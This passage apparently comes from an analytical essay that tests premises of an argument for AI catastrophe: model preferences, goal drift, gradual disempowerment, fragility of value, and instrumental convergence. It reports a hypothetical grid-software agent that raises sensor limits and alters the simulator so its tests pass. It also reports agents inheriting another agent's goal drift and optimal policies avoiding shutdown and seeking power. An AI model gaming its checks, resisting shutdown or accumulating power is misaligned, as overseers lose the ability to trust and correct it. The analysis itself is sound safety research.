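Here π*ₖ* is the probability that ranking *k* governs the choice, θ*ᵢₖ* is item *i*'s score in that ranking, σ converts a difference in scores into a probability, and α*ₖ* is the chance of a coin toss. On the moral dilemmas, GPT-OSS 20B behaved as if it had nearly four rankings and Gemma 4 31B as if it had one. Human respondents, taken together, behaved as if they had between two and three.

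Even if it takes several rankings to explain a model's answers, the model may not have several sets of values. It took about four to explain DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers about which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. That question has a correct answer, so at least some of this variety comes from patchy knowledge or competing rules of thumb. The need for several rankings is also consistent with the high accuracy that Zhou and Ackerman report, because one ranking can predict most choices and still leave a pattern in the rest. On present evidence, models have fairly consistent leanings that nobody chose. These leanings differ from model to model and don't always amount to one scale of value.

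### Preferences and conduct

A ranking matters for the argument only if it affects what a system does. Zhou and Ackerman asked their seven models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. They told each model that if its work won a competition, the sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Other models judged the work without knowing which outcome was at stake. In 8,400 comparisons, the work done for a preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

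The models could have done better, because their work won 76.8 per cent of its comparisons when they were just told to make a strong effort. But they didn't work harder for what they had said they preferred. This counts against the idea that present models already pursue hidden goals, though not decisively. A model with such goals may still do equally good work for any sponsor, as a conscientious translator does whichever charity gets the fee, or it might not treat a sponsor in a prompt as real.

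Goals that people give to models in instructions can also shift during a long task. *Technical Report* (2025), a study of this "goal drift", followed agents (models that act over many steps) through more than 100,000 tokens (word fragments). All of them drifted more when the task required them to adapt over a long period and something in the environment pushed them towards another goal. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), newer agents instructed to maximise profits for a fictional hedge fund mostly kept to that goal under pressure. But when they took over from a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often continued its drift. One weak agent in a chain of AI systems could therefore lead the rest to pursue a goal that none of their instructions contained.

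Better resistance to drift also carries a risk. *Inherited Goal Drift* points out that deceptive agents are currently less dangerous because agents cannot hold a goal over long periods. As agents get better at this, it matters more which goal they hold.

### Goals adopted on reflection

A system able to examine its own values might revise them, particularly if they conflict. It would then choose its own goal, but it would have to start from the values it already had. If those came from human writing, it would start with human concerns, though it might not keep them as it made its values consistent.

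Suppose a system has three equally weighted rankings of safety, freedom and the welfare of future generations. The first puts safety first, then freedom, then future generations; the second puts freedom first, then future generations, then safety; and the third puts future generations first, then safety, then freedom. Safety ranks above freedom in two of the three, freedom above future generations in two, and future generations above safety in two. This cycle is the voting paradox that the Marquis de Condorcet described in the eighteenth century. Chawla and colleagues suggest that something like it explains the cycles in models' choices.

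To reach a consistent goal, a machine would have to break the cycle somewhere. Whatever it put first would be something people care about, but the order would depend on a tie-breaking rule that no human had endorsed. The choice would matter, because a world arranged for maximum safety would be very different from one arranged for maximum freedom. So reflection need not exclude human interests, but it can determine which of them take priority. If a system's starting values included little concern for people, reflection alone would give it no obvious reason to add more, unless moral knowledge can supply one. There is little direct evidence either way, since present models have not had the time or independence to rebuild their values completely.

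### Competition without a chooser

People could also lose their say even if no AI had a goal its owner would object to. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because they need human participation, and that this need weakens as AI replaces people. The firms, governments and ideas that compete most successfully would then shape the future, whatever they promote, without anyone deciding what the overall goal should be.

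Wages and other payments for labour make up around 60 per cent of US output, and consumer spending around 70 per cent. Cafés provide coffee because customers have money, and most customers have money because they do useful work. If AI does that work better and more cheaply, they lose that income and businesses turn to whoever is still spending. A firm that insisted on human approval for every decision would lose to faster rivals, so even managers who disliked letting AI decide without approval would have to allow it.

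States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues attribute much of the growth of public education and political rights to this dependence. They compare future states to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and can listen less to their citizens. A government that taxed AI companies would depend less on its citizens' taxes, and if it relied on automated security forces, it would not have to worry, as even dictators do now, that the police will refuse to shoot. Culture has had a similar safeguard, because an ideology that destroys its followers usually dies with them. Such an ideology could survive without living followers if AI systems could spread it.

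Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In the milder one, people remain comfortable but have less and less influence over an economy that mainly serves AI operations. In the more severe one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people can't meet their basic needs. Attempts to protect people in one area can weaken them in another. For example, if the state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people can buy food again, but they rely for that income on a government that no longer needs them.

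*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such accounts assume uninterrupted technological progress. If AI stalled while firms and governments still needed many human workers, people would keep their bargaining power. This is a fair criticism of a forecast, but it has less force against Tegmark's claim, which is about what happens once a superintelligence exists.

A stronger reply is that people have sources of power other than their usefulness. When wages disappear, the income goes to whoever owns the machines, and the owners are people, pension funds and governments. Retired people do little paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote. Norway has earned huge sums from oil for decades and is still a democracy. AI systems that served their users well could also warn people who were losing influence and help them organise to keep it.

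Kulveit and colleagues accept that ownership and redistribution might keep people prosperous. But property and votes protect people only if institutions enforce them, and Norwegians have staffed Norway's courts, police and civil service throughout. Even if each AI system does what its owner asks, a company may still have to cut people out to survive. The mechanism is likely to weaken one important protection, but people may still build another while they have the power to do so, and rights they secure early may prove hard to remove.

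Exclusion can happen this way without any ultimate goal, so people could be harmed even if the argument's first premise is false. This route also explains why people might give up control gradually. Each delegation helps someone keep up with a competitor, and none prompts people to consider the purpose of the whole arrangement.

### Knowing what people value and pursuing it

The way current language models learn, however, gives some reason for hope. They learn from human writing, and Heylighen argues that they absorb values along with facts because values indicate what is relevant to a question. Older discussions of AI often imagined a machine that understood the physical world but not people. In a classic example, a robot told to make dinner finds the fridge empty and cooks the family cat. Current models have learned that families don't want to eat their cats. Heylighen adds that models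 take their goals from users' prompts and have no drive of their own to survive or dominate, unlike organisms, which evolved such drives because they must keep themselves alive.

Developers build on what the models have learned. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and OpenAI's Model Spec describe at length the conduct the companies want, including how a model should weigh helpfulness against harm. A superintelligence descended from such models might start with a detailed, if imperfect, version of human values, even if no one had answered Tegmark's philosophical questions. Where those questions remained open, it would draw on what people have written about how to live. If so, the second premise is false for the kind of AI that companies are building.

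The weak point is the assumption that a system that knows what people value will pursue it. In the optimiser's formula, this knowledge improves *P*(*w* | *a*), the prediction of what an action will lead to, including how people will react. The system acts for people's sake only if what they value also enters *U*(*w*), the score given to each outcome. A confidence trickster, for example, uses his knowledge of what his victims love and fear against them.

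Models' knowledge is broad but unreliable in the details. Khan and colleagues asked models to answer 180 survey questions as people from each of 15 countries would. With ordinary prompts, the models' answers were on average 6.14 times as far from the human answers as the countries' answers were from one another. Optimised prompts reduced the figure to 1.94, so people from another country were still better stand-ins than the models. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested models' estimates of what a person would pay for things. The difference between the prices for two items should equal the payment that would make the person indifferent to swapping them. The models' estimates did not fit any single utility function in this way. These faults matter now, but a superintelligence would presumably understand people far better, so ignorance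 is unlikely to be the lasting problem.

There is less evidence about whether models pursue the values they learn, and it is mixed. Zhou and Ackerman found that models wrote worse when success would fund a harmful cause. That work won only 40.5 per cent of comparisons against work with no cause attached. Learned values, or at least learned aversions, can therefore affect what a model does even when nobody asks it to act on them. Mazeika and colleagues found that preferences can also be retrained. Training Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to match the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly raised its agreement with the majority from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. A larger language model simulated the citizens, six for each question, so the training target was a model's idea of what Americans want. The result also shows only that the model's answers changed. On open-ended questions afterwards, the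 same model chose its highest-utility option just 30 per cent of the time.

If, as Heylighen claims, models get their goals from prompts, they are less likely to seek power spontaneously, but whoever writes the prompt chooses the goal. The trading agents in *Inherited Goal Drift* pursued profit because someone told them to. After a handover, no later prompt could change the system's course, so the last instruction it accepted might in effect become its ultimate goal.

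The second premise therefore needs to be weaker. A system trained on human writing would probably pursue many things people care about, but also have tendencies nobody chose and pursue whatever its builders were competing for. Written statements of values can improve that mixture, and could even tell the system how to work out what its goals should be, which is the idea behind indirect normativity. But a document affects the model only through training, which has side effects, and the people who write it expect to revise it. Anthropic's constitution gives special priority, for the present period, to not undermining human oversight, so that people can catch and correct what training got wrong. That is a sensible stopgap while people can still retrain the model, but human oversight would end with a handover of control.

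## What optimisation does to the things a goal leaves out

A superintelligence trained on human writing would probably start with many human values, but some would be missing and others slightly wrong. According to the argument's third premise, such small faults become large because optimisation drives whatever the goal omits to a minimum. Yudkowsky defended a strong version of this idea in 2009, when he called human value fragile. He put sympathy, boredom and consciousness at the top of a short list of important human qualities, and thought that a future lacking any one of them would lose most of its expected value.

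Boredom is a surprising example of what a goal can leave out. An agent that doesn't mind repetition will look for the best experience available and then repeat it for ever. If people left variety out of its goal, the universe might be filled with copies of the same delightful afternoon. That afternoon could contain love, music and good food, so the agent would have given people nearly everything they asked for, but most of them would still think the result a terrible waste.

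People's values have always varied, and grandparents who dislike their grandchildren's priorities don't usually conclude that the future is worthless. This is some evidence that value survives small changes. But no generation has had the power to arrange the whole world around its exact preferences, and the claim that value is fragile is about an agent that has that power. Yudkowsky argued for the claim from examples. Researchers have since built mathematical models of the problem, and the results depend heavily on each model's assumptions.

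### Attributes that compete for resources

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world by a list of numbers, *s* = (*s*₁, …, *s*_L), one for each attribute that people care about. Human utility *U*(*s*) rises whenever any attribute rises. Resources are limited, so a state is possible only if *C*(*s*) ≤ 0, where the function *C* also rises with every attribute. Each attribute *i* has a minimum value *bᵢ*. People give a robot a proxy goal that depends on only *J* of the *L* attributes, and the robot keeps raising the proxy's value for as long as it can.

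Their first theorem concerns the attributes that the proxy omits. If the robot's optimisation settles down to a final state *s*\*, then

$$s^{*}_k = b_k \quad \text{for every omitted attribute } k$$

Every attribute the goal leaves out ends up at its minimum. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the robot has reached the best state for its goal, but an omitted attribute is still above its minimum. The robot could lower that attribute slightly and spend the freed resources on an attribute the goal includes. This would raise its score, so the state was not the best one.

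The argument depends on the assumption that lowering one attribute always frees resources for another. This is often true, since land under houses can't grow wheat. But it is false when an attribute the goal leaves out supports one it includes. For example, a farmer who cares only about present and future harvests will still look after the soil. People would be protected in the same way while an AI needed their labour to achieve its goal, but they would lose that protection once the AI found a substitute.

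### Mild losses and total losses

The theorem doesn't establish how much people lose when an attribute reaches its floor. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing. Users' attention and screen space are limited, which the model represents by capping the sum of the squares of the four attributes at 100. Revenue is easy to measure and wellbeing extremely hard, so the designers tell the system to maximise only revenue and engagement quality.

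Suppose no attribute can fall below zero and overall value is the sum of the four. The best possible state gives each attribute 5, for a total of 20. A system that maximises only two attributes will raise each of them to 7.07 and reduce the other two to zero, for a total of 14.1. The designers lose about 30 per cent of the possible value, which is disappointing but not catastrophic.

Suppose instead that overall value is the product of the four attributes. The best state is still 5 each, with a value of 625, but optimising the two-attribute goal reduces the value to zero. Raising the floor so that no attribute can fall below 1 helps only a little, because the system then ends at 7, 7, 1 and 1, which keeps most of the best state's sum but only about 8 per cent of its product.

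| Final state | Value as a sum | Value as a product |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 20 | 625 |
| 7.07, 7.07, 0, 0 | 14.1 | 0 |
| 7, 7, 1, 1 | 16 | 49 |

The contrast grows with the number of attributes. Under the same limit on squares, and if no attribute can fall below zero, a goal that includes *J* of *L* attributes keeps a fraction √(*J*/*L*) of the greatest possible sum. If people care about 100 things and the goal leaves out one, they keep 99.5 per cent of the sum and none of the product. So value is robust to an omission if its parts can substitute for one another, but not if each part is necessary for the rest to count.

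Human values seem to include both kinds. Consciousness is plausibly necessary, since love and music are worth little if nobody experiences them, but people could have excellent lives without a variety of cheeses. Whatever one thinks about value, many of the things people need to survive multiply together rather than add up. Plenty of food doesn't make up for a lack of oxygen, and neither helps at 200 degrees. A goal that omitted one of these requirements could therefore lead to extinction, even if it included all the others. This makes the case for fragility stronger when the concern is survival than when it is a less rich life.

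Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove a more alarming theorem, about when optimisation makes people arbitrarily badly off. It requires the set of states that are both affordable and reasonably good,

$$\{\,s : C(s) \le 0 \ \text{ and }\ U(s) \ge u\,\},$$

to be compact for every level of utility *u*. Roughly, this means that anyone who changes the world far enough in any direction reaches a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Compactness holds if and only if, for every level *u*, every incomplete proxy and every omitted attribute, a sufficiently low floor for that attribute guarantees that optimisation pushes utility down to *u* or below.

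The condition about floors matters a great deal, because when attributes have a floor, people who start in a poor enough state can benefit even from a goal that omits half of what they care about. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth gives an example with two attributes, *x* and *y*, which might be happiness and beauty. Neither can fall below zero, the limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and value is *x* + *y*. An agent that maximises only *x* ends at about (4.25, 0), where value is about 4.25. This is a loss if the world started at (3, 3), where value was 6, but a gain if it started at (2, 2), where value was 4.

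Neth also finds compactness too demanding, because it rules out every utility function with a lower limit. Optimisation can surely do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. His replacement, "Actual Balance", is a condition on the world as it is now, *s*₀. Some omitted attribute *k* must be above its floor today, and every possible state in which *k* is at its floor must be worse than today:

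$$U(s_0) > U(s) \quad \text{for every possible } s \text{ with } s_k = b_k$$

Together with the first theorem, this implies that optimisation eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing. It requires only a ranking of states from better to worse, not exact measurements of value. Breathable air probably meets the condition. People have it now, and no improvement elsewhere would compensate them for losing all of it. If a machine's goal omitted air, and the machine could gain something by using it up, pursuing the goal to the end would be worse for people than leaving the world alone.

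### Correcting the goal along the way

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose that people should keep changing the proxy as the world changes. At regular intervals, they look at the current state and either give the robot a new goal or switch it off. To choose the goal, they calculate each attribute's sensitivity, which is how much utility a small amount of resources would buy if spent on that attribute:

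$$\text{sensitivity of } i = \frac{\partial U/\partial s_i}{\partial C/\partial s_i}$$

If overall value is the sum of the attributes, the sensitivity of an attribute in the recommendation example is 1/(2*sᵢ*), so the scarcest attribute has the highest sensitivity. Suppose the system starts at 8, 4, 4 and 2, for a total of 18. The designers tell it to maximise the sum of the first and last attributes, which have the lowest and highest sensitivity, and to leave the other two unchanged. The first and last attributes both move to 5.83, and the total rises to 19.7. In the next round the designers pair a 5.83 with a 4, and both become 5. A third round brings the remaining 5.83 and 4 to 5 as well. The system has then reached the best possible state, although no goal included more than two attributes.

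Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this procedure always converges to the best state under certain smoothness conditions. The procedure requires the robot to hold the omitted attributes constant in each round, which is difficult if nobody has listed them. They also prove a weaker guarantee for a robot that may reduce omitted attributes but never wastes resources. If its goal consists of the attributes with the highest sensitivities, and people update the goal often enough, each small step makes the world better. Without either restriction, the robot might sacrifice a huge amount of one attribute for a tiny gain in another, and the safest policy is to switch it off immediately.

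Neth doubts that people could carry this out. People use proxies because they can't measure everything they care about, but to calculate sensitivities they would have to measure every attribute and its effect on overall value. He suggests a more modest version, in which people need to know only whether things are getting better or worse. When things get worse, they stop, look for a better proxy and start again. This method may never reach the best state, but a government could follow it.

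Both versions depend on people being able to stop the system or change its goal, and on the system working slowly enough for them to notice what is happening. After ceding control, people could no longer stop it or change its goal. An incomplete goal that is a useful step under supervision can therefore be disastrous as a final instruction.

### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that an agent with a bad goal is much more dangerous than an agent with no idea what it is doing. They compare two imaginary robots. A humanoid robot controlled by a neural network with random settings would fall over and lie on the floor, doing neither good nor harm. A superintelligent robot with a random goal but an excellent understanding of the world would do everything it could to bring about whichever outcome scores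 highest, and that outcome may look nothing like the world people live in.

The difference arises because good outcomes are rare among conceivable outcomes. Random behaviour mostly leaves the world as it was, and people have already made that world fairly habitable. Competent behaviour can reach outcomes very different from the present, and if the goal has nothing to do with human preferences, the result is in effect a random draw from an enormous set of outcomes, nearly all of them worthless to people. Marklund and colleagues define a catastrophe as a result worse than a safety threshold, which they place somewhere between the result of random behaviour and the result of competently pursuing such a goal.

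They then ask how much the goal must reflect what people want if a very capable agent is to stay above the threshold. Let *r*\* be people's true scores for outcomes and *r̂* the scores the agent uses. The mutual information *I*(*r*\*; *r̂*) measures, in bits, how much the second reveals about the first, and people can't convey the goal in a message shorter than that. The theorem sets a minimum:

$$I(r^{*};\hat r)\ \ge\ \frac{1}{p}\; D\big(\text{Bern}(V^{\dagger})\,\|\,\text{Bern}(\varepsilon)\big)$$

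Here *V*† is the safety threshold, and ε, which is close to zero, is the average value of competently pursuing a random goal, plus half the standard deviation of that value. Bern(*x*) is a coin that lands heads with probability *x*, and *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence that de Blanc used to compare world models. The divergence grows as good outcomes become rarer. The number *p* is the highest chance a capable agent has of bringing about any single outcome if it tries.

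The factor 1/*p* arises because a safe outcome doesn't help if the agent can't reach it. If the highest-ranked outcome under its goal is out of reach, the agent tries the next one, and so on down the ranking. When each outcome has only a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, roughly the top million must be mostly safe.

If *V*† is 0.5, ε is 0.001 and *p* is one in a million, the minimum is about four million bits, or half a megabyte, which is less than many phone photos. Marklund and colleagues have far larger amounts in mind. They consider an AI that writes and runs software for a company, and treat an outcome as a record of everything the AI will observe. Specifying one such record might take terabytes, and a sufficient list of alternatives might contain millions or billions of records.

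The theorem gives such figures by assuming that outcomes are independent, meaning that the value of one gives no information about the value of any other. Human values aren't like this, since someone who learns that people hate being tortured on Mondays can guess that they hate it on Tuesdays too. Marklund and colleagues therefore prove a second version, which groups outcomes into classes. Outcomes in the same class have the same value, but the values of different classes are still independent. In this version, *p* is the chance of reaching some outcome in the class that is easiest to reach.

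They argue that *p* could remain tiny, because similar outcomes may all be attainable or all be out of reach. This is doubtful for broad classes of outcomes. "Everyone is alive and free" covers a vast number of possible futures, and an agent that couldn't bring about one of them could probably bring about another. If *p* were close to 1, the minimum in the example would fall from four million bits to four. Four bits might not be enough, since the theorem gives only a minimum, but the theorem would no longer show that safety requires an impractical amount of information. The result is therefore more convincing for a goal that amounts to a list of separate judgements than for one that captures general principles.

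Marklund and colleagues also give a more concrete example, in which a coding agent manages the software of an electricity grid. Its score depends on the number of power cuts and on whether the software passes simulated safety tests. Most cuts happen because protective equipment shuts down a line when a sensor reading exceeds a limit, so the agent raises the limits. It also alters the simulator so that the software still passes. The score improves while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows. Engineers who noticed could correct this fault and later ones, but they couldn't list every possible fault in advance.

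Their most hopeful result is about agents with limited capability. They model such an agent by making it pay a price for departing from ordinary uninformed behaviour. It chooses a set of probabilities *P* over courses of action to maximise

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_P[\hat r] - D(P\,\|\,P_0)$$

where *P*₀ spreads the probability evenly over the best courses available to someone who knows nothing, and λ is the strength of optimisation. Provided that some of those courses sometimes turn out better than others, there is a goal and a value of λ that together do better than uninformed behaviour. This is true even if the goal contains only a tiny amount of information about human preferences. Marklund and colleagues call it "Goldilocks' Law". It proves that a suitable goal and strength exist but doesn't explain how to find them, and someone who turned λ up in search of better results could pass the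 safe level without knowing it.

### One wrong value in four

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) ask in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* whether it would be good enough for training to produce a goal that agrees with people's values almost everywhere. In their model, *f* is the value people assign to each state of the world and *g* is the value the agent assigns, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent's trainers can guarantee that *f* and *g* differ in at most a fraction β of states. Cross and colleagues call *g* catastrophic if optimising it more and more powerfully always brings the expected value of *f* down to its lowest possible level.

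In one example, an agent controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach. People prefer both trains to go straight. If one train turns, it is delayed, and if both turn, they crash. The agent agrees with people about everything except the crash.

| What the trains do | Value to people | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
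| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The Boltzmann optimiser, one of the types that Cross and colleagues describe, gives each state a probability proportional to its starting probability times *e*^(*k g*(*x*)), where *k* is the optimiser's power. Suppose all four states start equally likely. With no optimisation, the expected value to people is 0.5. At a power of 10, the agent causes a crash about 70 per cent of the time and the expected value falls to 0.26, whereas an agent with people's own values would raise it to 0.87. At a power of 50, a crash is more than 99 per cent likely. The agent's values are equally wrong at every power, but they do little harm when its power is low.

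For a world with a finite number of states, |*X*|, Cross and colleagues prove that if people rate no state as perfect, and don't value all states equally, a catastrophic proxy satisfies the researchers' guarantee if and only if

$$\beta \ge \frac{1}{|X|}$$

A single wrong value is enough, however many states there are. The result depends on there being room at the top of the scale. Since people rate nothing at 1, the agent can give the worst state a 1 and prefer it to everything else. If people do rate some states as perfect, and use at least three different values overall, the agent must also be wrong about every one of those perfect states. The condition then becomes

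$$\beta \ge \frac{\text{number of perfect states} + 1}{|X|}$$

In a world with a million states, of which a thousand are perfect, it takes 1,001 errors to produce a catastrophic proxy. So people who would be fully satisfied with many different futures are safer than people who would accept only one.

The continuous version represents a world by *n* numbers between 0 and 1, such as the positions of atoms in a box. Both value functions are continuous and range from 0 to 1. The researchers draw states at random and make sure that the two functions rarely differ by more than a tolerance α:

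$$\Pr\big[\,|g(x)-f(x)| > \alpha\,\big] < \beta$$

Cross and colleagues prove that for every *f* and every choice of α and β between 0 and 1, some catastrophic proxy passes this test. To build one, they start from people's own values and add a thin spike at the worst state, so that the agent rates that state highest. They can always make the spike narrow enough that random samples will almost never land on it. The proof requires that no single state has a positive chance of being sampled. If researchers always tested the worst state, they could exclude a total catastrophe, but proxies that led to outcomes arbitrarily close to one would still pass.

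### Whether training would find a catastrophic goal

Critics can reply that proving a catastrophic goal could pass a test, as one with a thin spike at the worst state could, does not show that training would produce such a goal. A million coin tosses could all land heads, but that is no reason to expect it. Cross and colleagues accept this, writing that the goal in their continuous proof is not particularly natural and that, with a strong enough test, they expect the most natural proxies to be well aligned with humanity. To estimate the danger, they would need to know how likely training is to produce each possible goal. Machine learning seems to favour simple functions, but a function's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it, so this preference alone doesn't determine the probabilities.

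The railway goal is less artificial than the spike, because an agent could come to favour crashes through an ordinary scoring error. For instance, if its training score counted late arrivals, a train that crashed and never arrived might not count as late. Such an error is plausible in a narrow task, although engineers would expect it and test for crashes first.

The theorem that Marklund and colleagues proved in 2026 avoids part of this objection. It covers every goal that contains too little information about human preferences, rather than one peculiar goal, and it concerns average results. But it relies on the unrealistic assumption that outcomes are independent.

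*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, gives a more direct answer for one small case. An assistant sees a woman called Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. If she eats them for her health and the assistant mistakes that means for an end, it will cook more vegetables when it should be looking for a healthier ice cream.

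They show how serious this mistake can be using an example with three states. An agent usually waits in a common state, worth 0 per step. From there it can try to move to an intermediate state, worth −1, and then to a goal state with a large reward, after which it returns to the common state. Suppose the reward is 20 and each attempt to leave the common state succeeds one time in a hundred. An agent that always moves on takes 102 steps on average to complete the circuit and earns about 0.19 per step. Now suppose the agent's learned goal treats the intermediate state as worth +1, because people welcome arriving there. By that goal, the agent does best to stay in the intermediate state forever, since it earns 1 per step there and would earn only about 0.21 by moving on. By people's true values, staying there earns −1 per step, the worst possible result.

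Marklund and colleagues show that a standard method of learning from human choices produces this error. People choose between two short sequences of events, and the method assumes they pick the one with more reward. But people also consider what is likely to happen next, so they prefer a sequence that ends in the intermediate state to one that ends in the common state. When each comparison covers a single step, the method treats people's expectations about the future as rewards, even with unlimited data. In the three-state world, this leads to the worst result whenever the final reward exceeds a threshold slightly above 1.

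So an ordinary training method can produce a catastrophic goal without bad luck. But the example is tiny, and Marklund and colleagues designed it to be sensitive to this error. They expect the same problem wherever the best states are hard to revisit and the states leading to them are unpleasant but easy to stay in. They leave a general theorem to future work.

### Goals that include everything but weigh it wrongly

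Neth points out that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider only proxies that omit some attributes. A proxy could instead include every attribute but simplify how they combine. For example, people who don't know how much weight each attribute deserves might weight them all equally. Training on human writing probably exposes a model to nearly everything people care about, so its faults may well lie in how it combines those things.

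Cross and colleagues answer this objection directly. They consider agents whose scores rise with every attribute that people value, but which trade the attributes off differently. Such an agent always ends up on the frontier of what is possible, where nobody can increase one attribute without reducing another. If the range of possible states is bounded, a proxy of this kind can force human value down to some level η if and only if the frontier contains a point *s*\* that people value that little:

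$$U(s^{*}) \le \eta$$

Their example is an AI that runs a restaurant and cares about both the number of meals served and the customers' satisfaction. One point on the frontier between meals and satisfaction is serving as many meals as possible and satisfying nobody. A goal can increase with both meals and satisfaction and still have its maximum at that point.

This answer is again about existence, and moderate errors in the weights can be fairly harmless. If the system in the earlier example, with four attributes whose squares add up to 100, maximises their sum but counts the first attribute double, it ends at 7.56 for the first and 3.78 for each of the others. The true sum is 18.9 out of a possible 20, and the product is 408 out of 625. Nobody would choose this result, but it is far better than the product of zero that comes from dropping two attributes.

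The outcome depends on the shape of the limit, as Cross and colleagues acknowledge. In this example the frontier is curved, so each further gain in one attribute requires giving up more of the others. Suppose instead that the four attributes can total at most 20. An agent that values each unit of the first at 1.01 and each unit of the rest at 1 will put all 20 into the first. If people value the product of the four, the result is worth zero to them, even though the agent's weights were off by only 1 per cent. Curved limits are common in ordinary life because, for example, farmers use their best land first and workers get tired. A superintelligence that could convert matter and energy freely from one use to another might face a limit closer to a straight line, and its goal itself would then need to include diminishing returns.

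### Stopping short of the limit

All the theorems about catastrophic proxies assume that the agent optimises perfectly or as close to perfectly as possible. Neth stresses that the results of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell hold only in the long run and don't establish how soon the harm begins. An incomplete goal may improve things for years first. Neth still thinks it would be foolish to assume that everyone now alive will be dead before the harm appears. He cites experiments by Gao and colleagues (2023), in which reinforcement learning with a simplified reward showed a similar pattern of overoptimisation. So in at least some practical cases, the effect doesn't require an infinitely powerful agent.

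The 2026 papers only partly answer this objection. The theorem about limited capability confirms that moderate optimisation can be beneficial, which partly supports the critics. Marklund and colleagues also note that developers usually stop training early and then deploy the model without further learning. Such a model isn't explicitly maximising anything while it works, and they leave open when it would behave as if it were. Cross and colleagues suggest building agents that choose from a range of good actions instead of always taking the best, but they don't show that developers will build them.

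For present systems, the gap between the models and reality is wide. It would be narrower for a superintelligence that had permanent control and planned consistently for a single goal, because it would have the means and all the time it needed to approach the limit. An agent with several shifting goals, or one that was satisfied with a good enough result, might leave many omitted things well above their floors. The third premise is therefore only as secure as the first. How much people would lose also depends on whether the omitted things compete with the goal and whether anything else can replace them.

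## Whether pursuing an arbitrary goal brings conflict with humans

An agent that cares nothing for people has a reason to harm them only if it gains something by doing so. The argument's fourth premise is that it usually would, because pursuing a goal requires power and resources that people need. The usual support for this premise is instrumental convergence, the claim that some means, such as survival, resources and power, serve almost any ultimate goal.

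Bostrom holds that certain things would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal, for a wide range of goals and situations, and infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's goals, better cognition, better technology and more resources. Later writers added power, which covers most of the others. The goal of calculating as many digits of π as possible doesn't involve people, but a machine with that goal would calculate more digits with more computers, and none if someone switched it off. Bostrom thought such a machine might have reason to harm people, because they could threaten it and because they are made of matter it could use.

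Max Tegmark's example of an anthill in the path of a hydroelectric scheme illustrates harm to creatures that pose no threat. In an October 2015 interview with Scientific American, *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover*, he contrasted it with stomping on an ant just for kicks, which the journalist said he wouldn't do. The scheme's manager doesn't have to defeat the ants, because he already controls the valley and has a use for it. Most of the academic dispute about instrumental convergence, however, is about whether an AI would try to gain power it doesn't yet have.

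### Keeping options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, gave the idea its first general mathematical form. They model the world as a finite set of states. At each step the agent chooses an action, which determines the probabilities of the next state, and receives a reward that depends on the state it is in. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns the most reward over time, with a discount factor γ for later rewards. They define power in state *s* as an agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

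$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^{*}_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

Here *R* is a reward function, *V*\* is the most reward an agent could expect from *s* onwards, and the average covers a range of reward functions. Subtracting *R*(*s*) removes the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer affect, and the fraction puts the result on the scale of a single reward. If the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state forever has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number, while an agent that can settle in either of two states has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

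Their main results concern what is optimal for "most" reward functions, where "most" is defined by taking a reward function, shuffling which states get which rewards, and counting how many of the shuffled versions favour each action. For example, suppose an agent can either shut down for good or enter a room and settle in one of two states, and the three final states have rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in some order. Shutdown has the highest reward in two of the six possible orders, so an agent that maximises its long-run average reward avoids shutdown in the other four. If the room had 99 states to settle in, the agent would avoid shutdown in 99% of the possible orders.

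Turner and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, if the options that follow one action contain a copy of those that follow another, the action with more options is optimal at least as often. They apply a similar result to Pac-Man, keeping the game's rules but replacing its score with arbitrary rewards. For most reward functions, avoiding the ghosts is best, because death leads to a single final screen, while a living player can still reach thousands of other situations.

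The proofs assume a finite, fully observable environment, an exactly optimal policy, and enough symmetry for one set of options to contain a copy of another. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that real tasks and trained agents often violate these assumptions, but they expect the main conclusions to carry over. Even in the model, seeking more power isn't always optimal. In one small environment, the action that leads to more power (3/4 versus 2/3) is optimal for only a third of random reward functions, because it is a detour for the rest.

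None of these theorems covers the effects on anyone else. Turner and colleagues conjecture that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but they write that nobody yet understands formally when seeking power in their sense takes power from others.

### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that discussions of the subject often run together:

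1. Power would help to achieve many different goals.
2. Many intelligent agents would therefore pursue power.
3. They would pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

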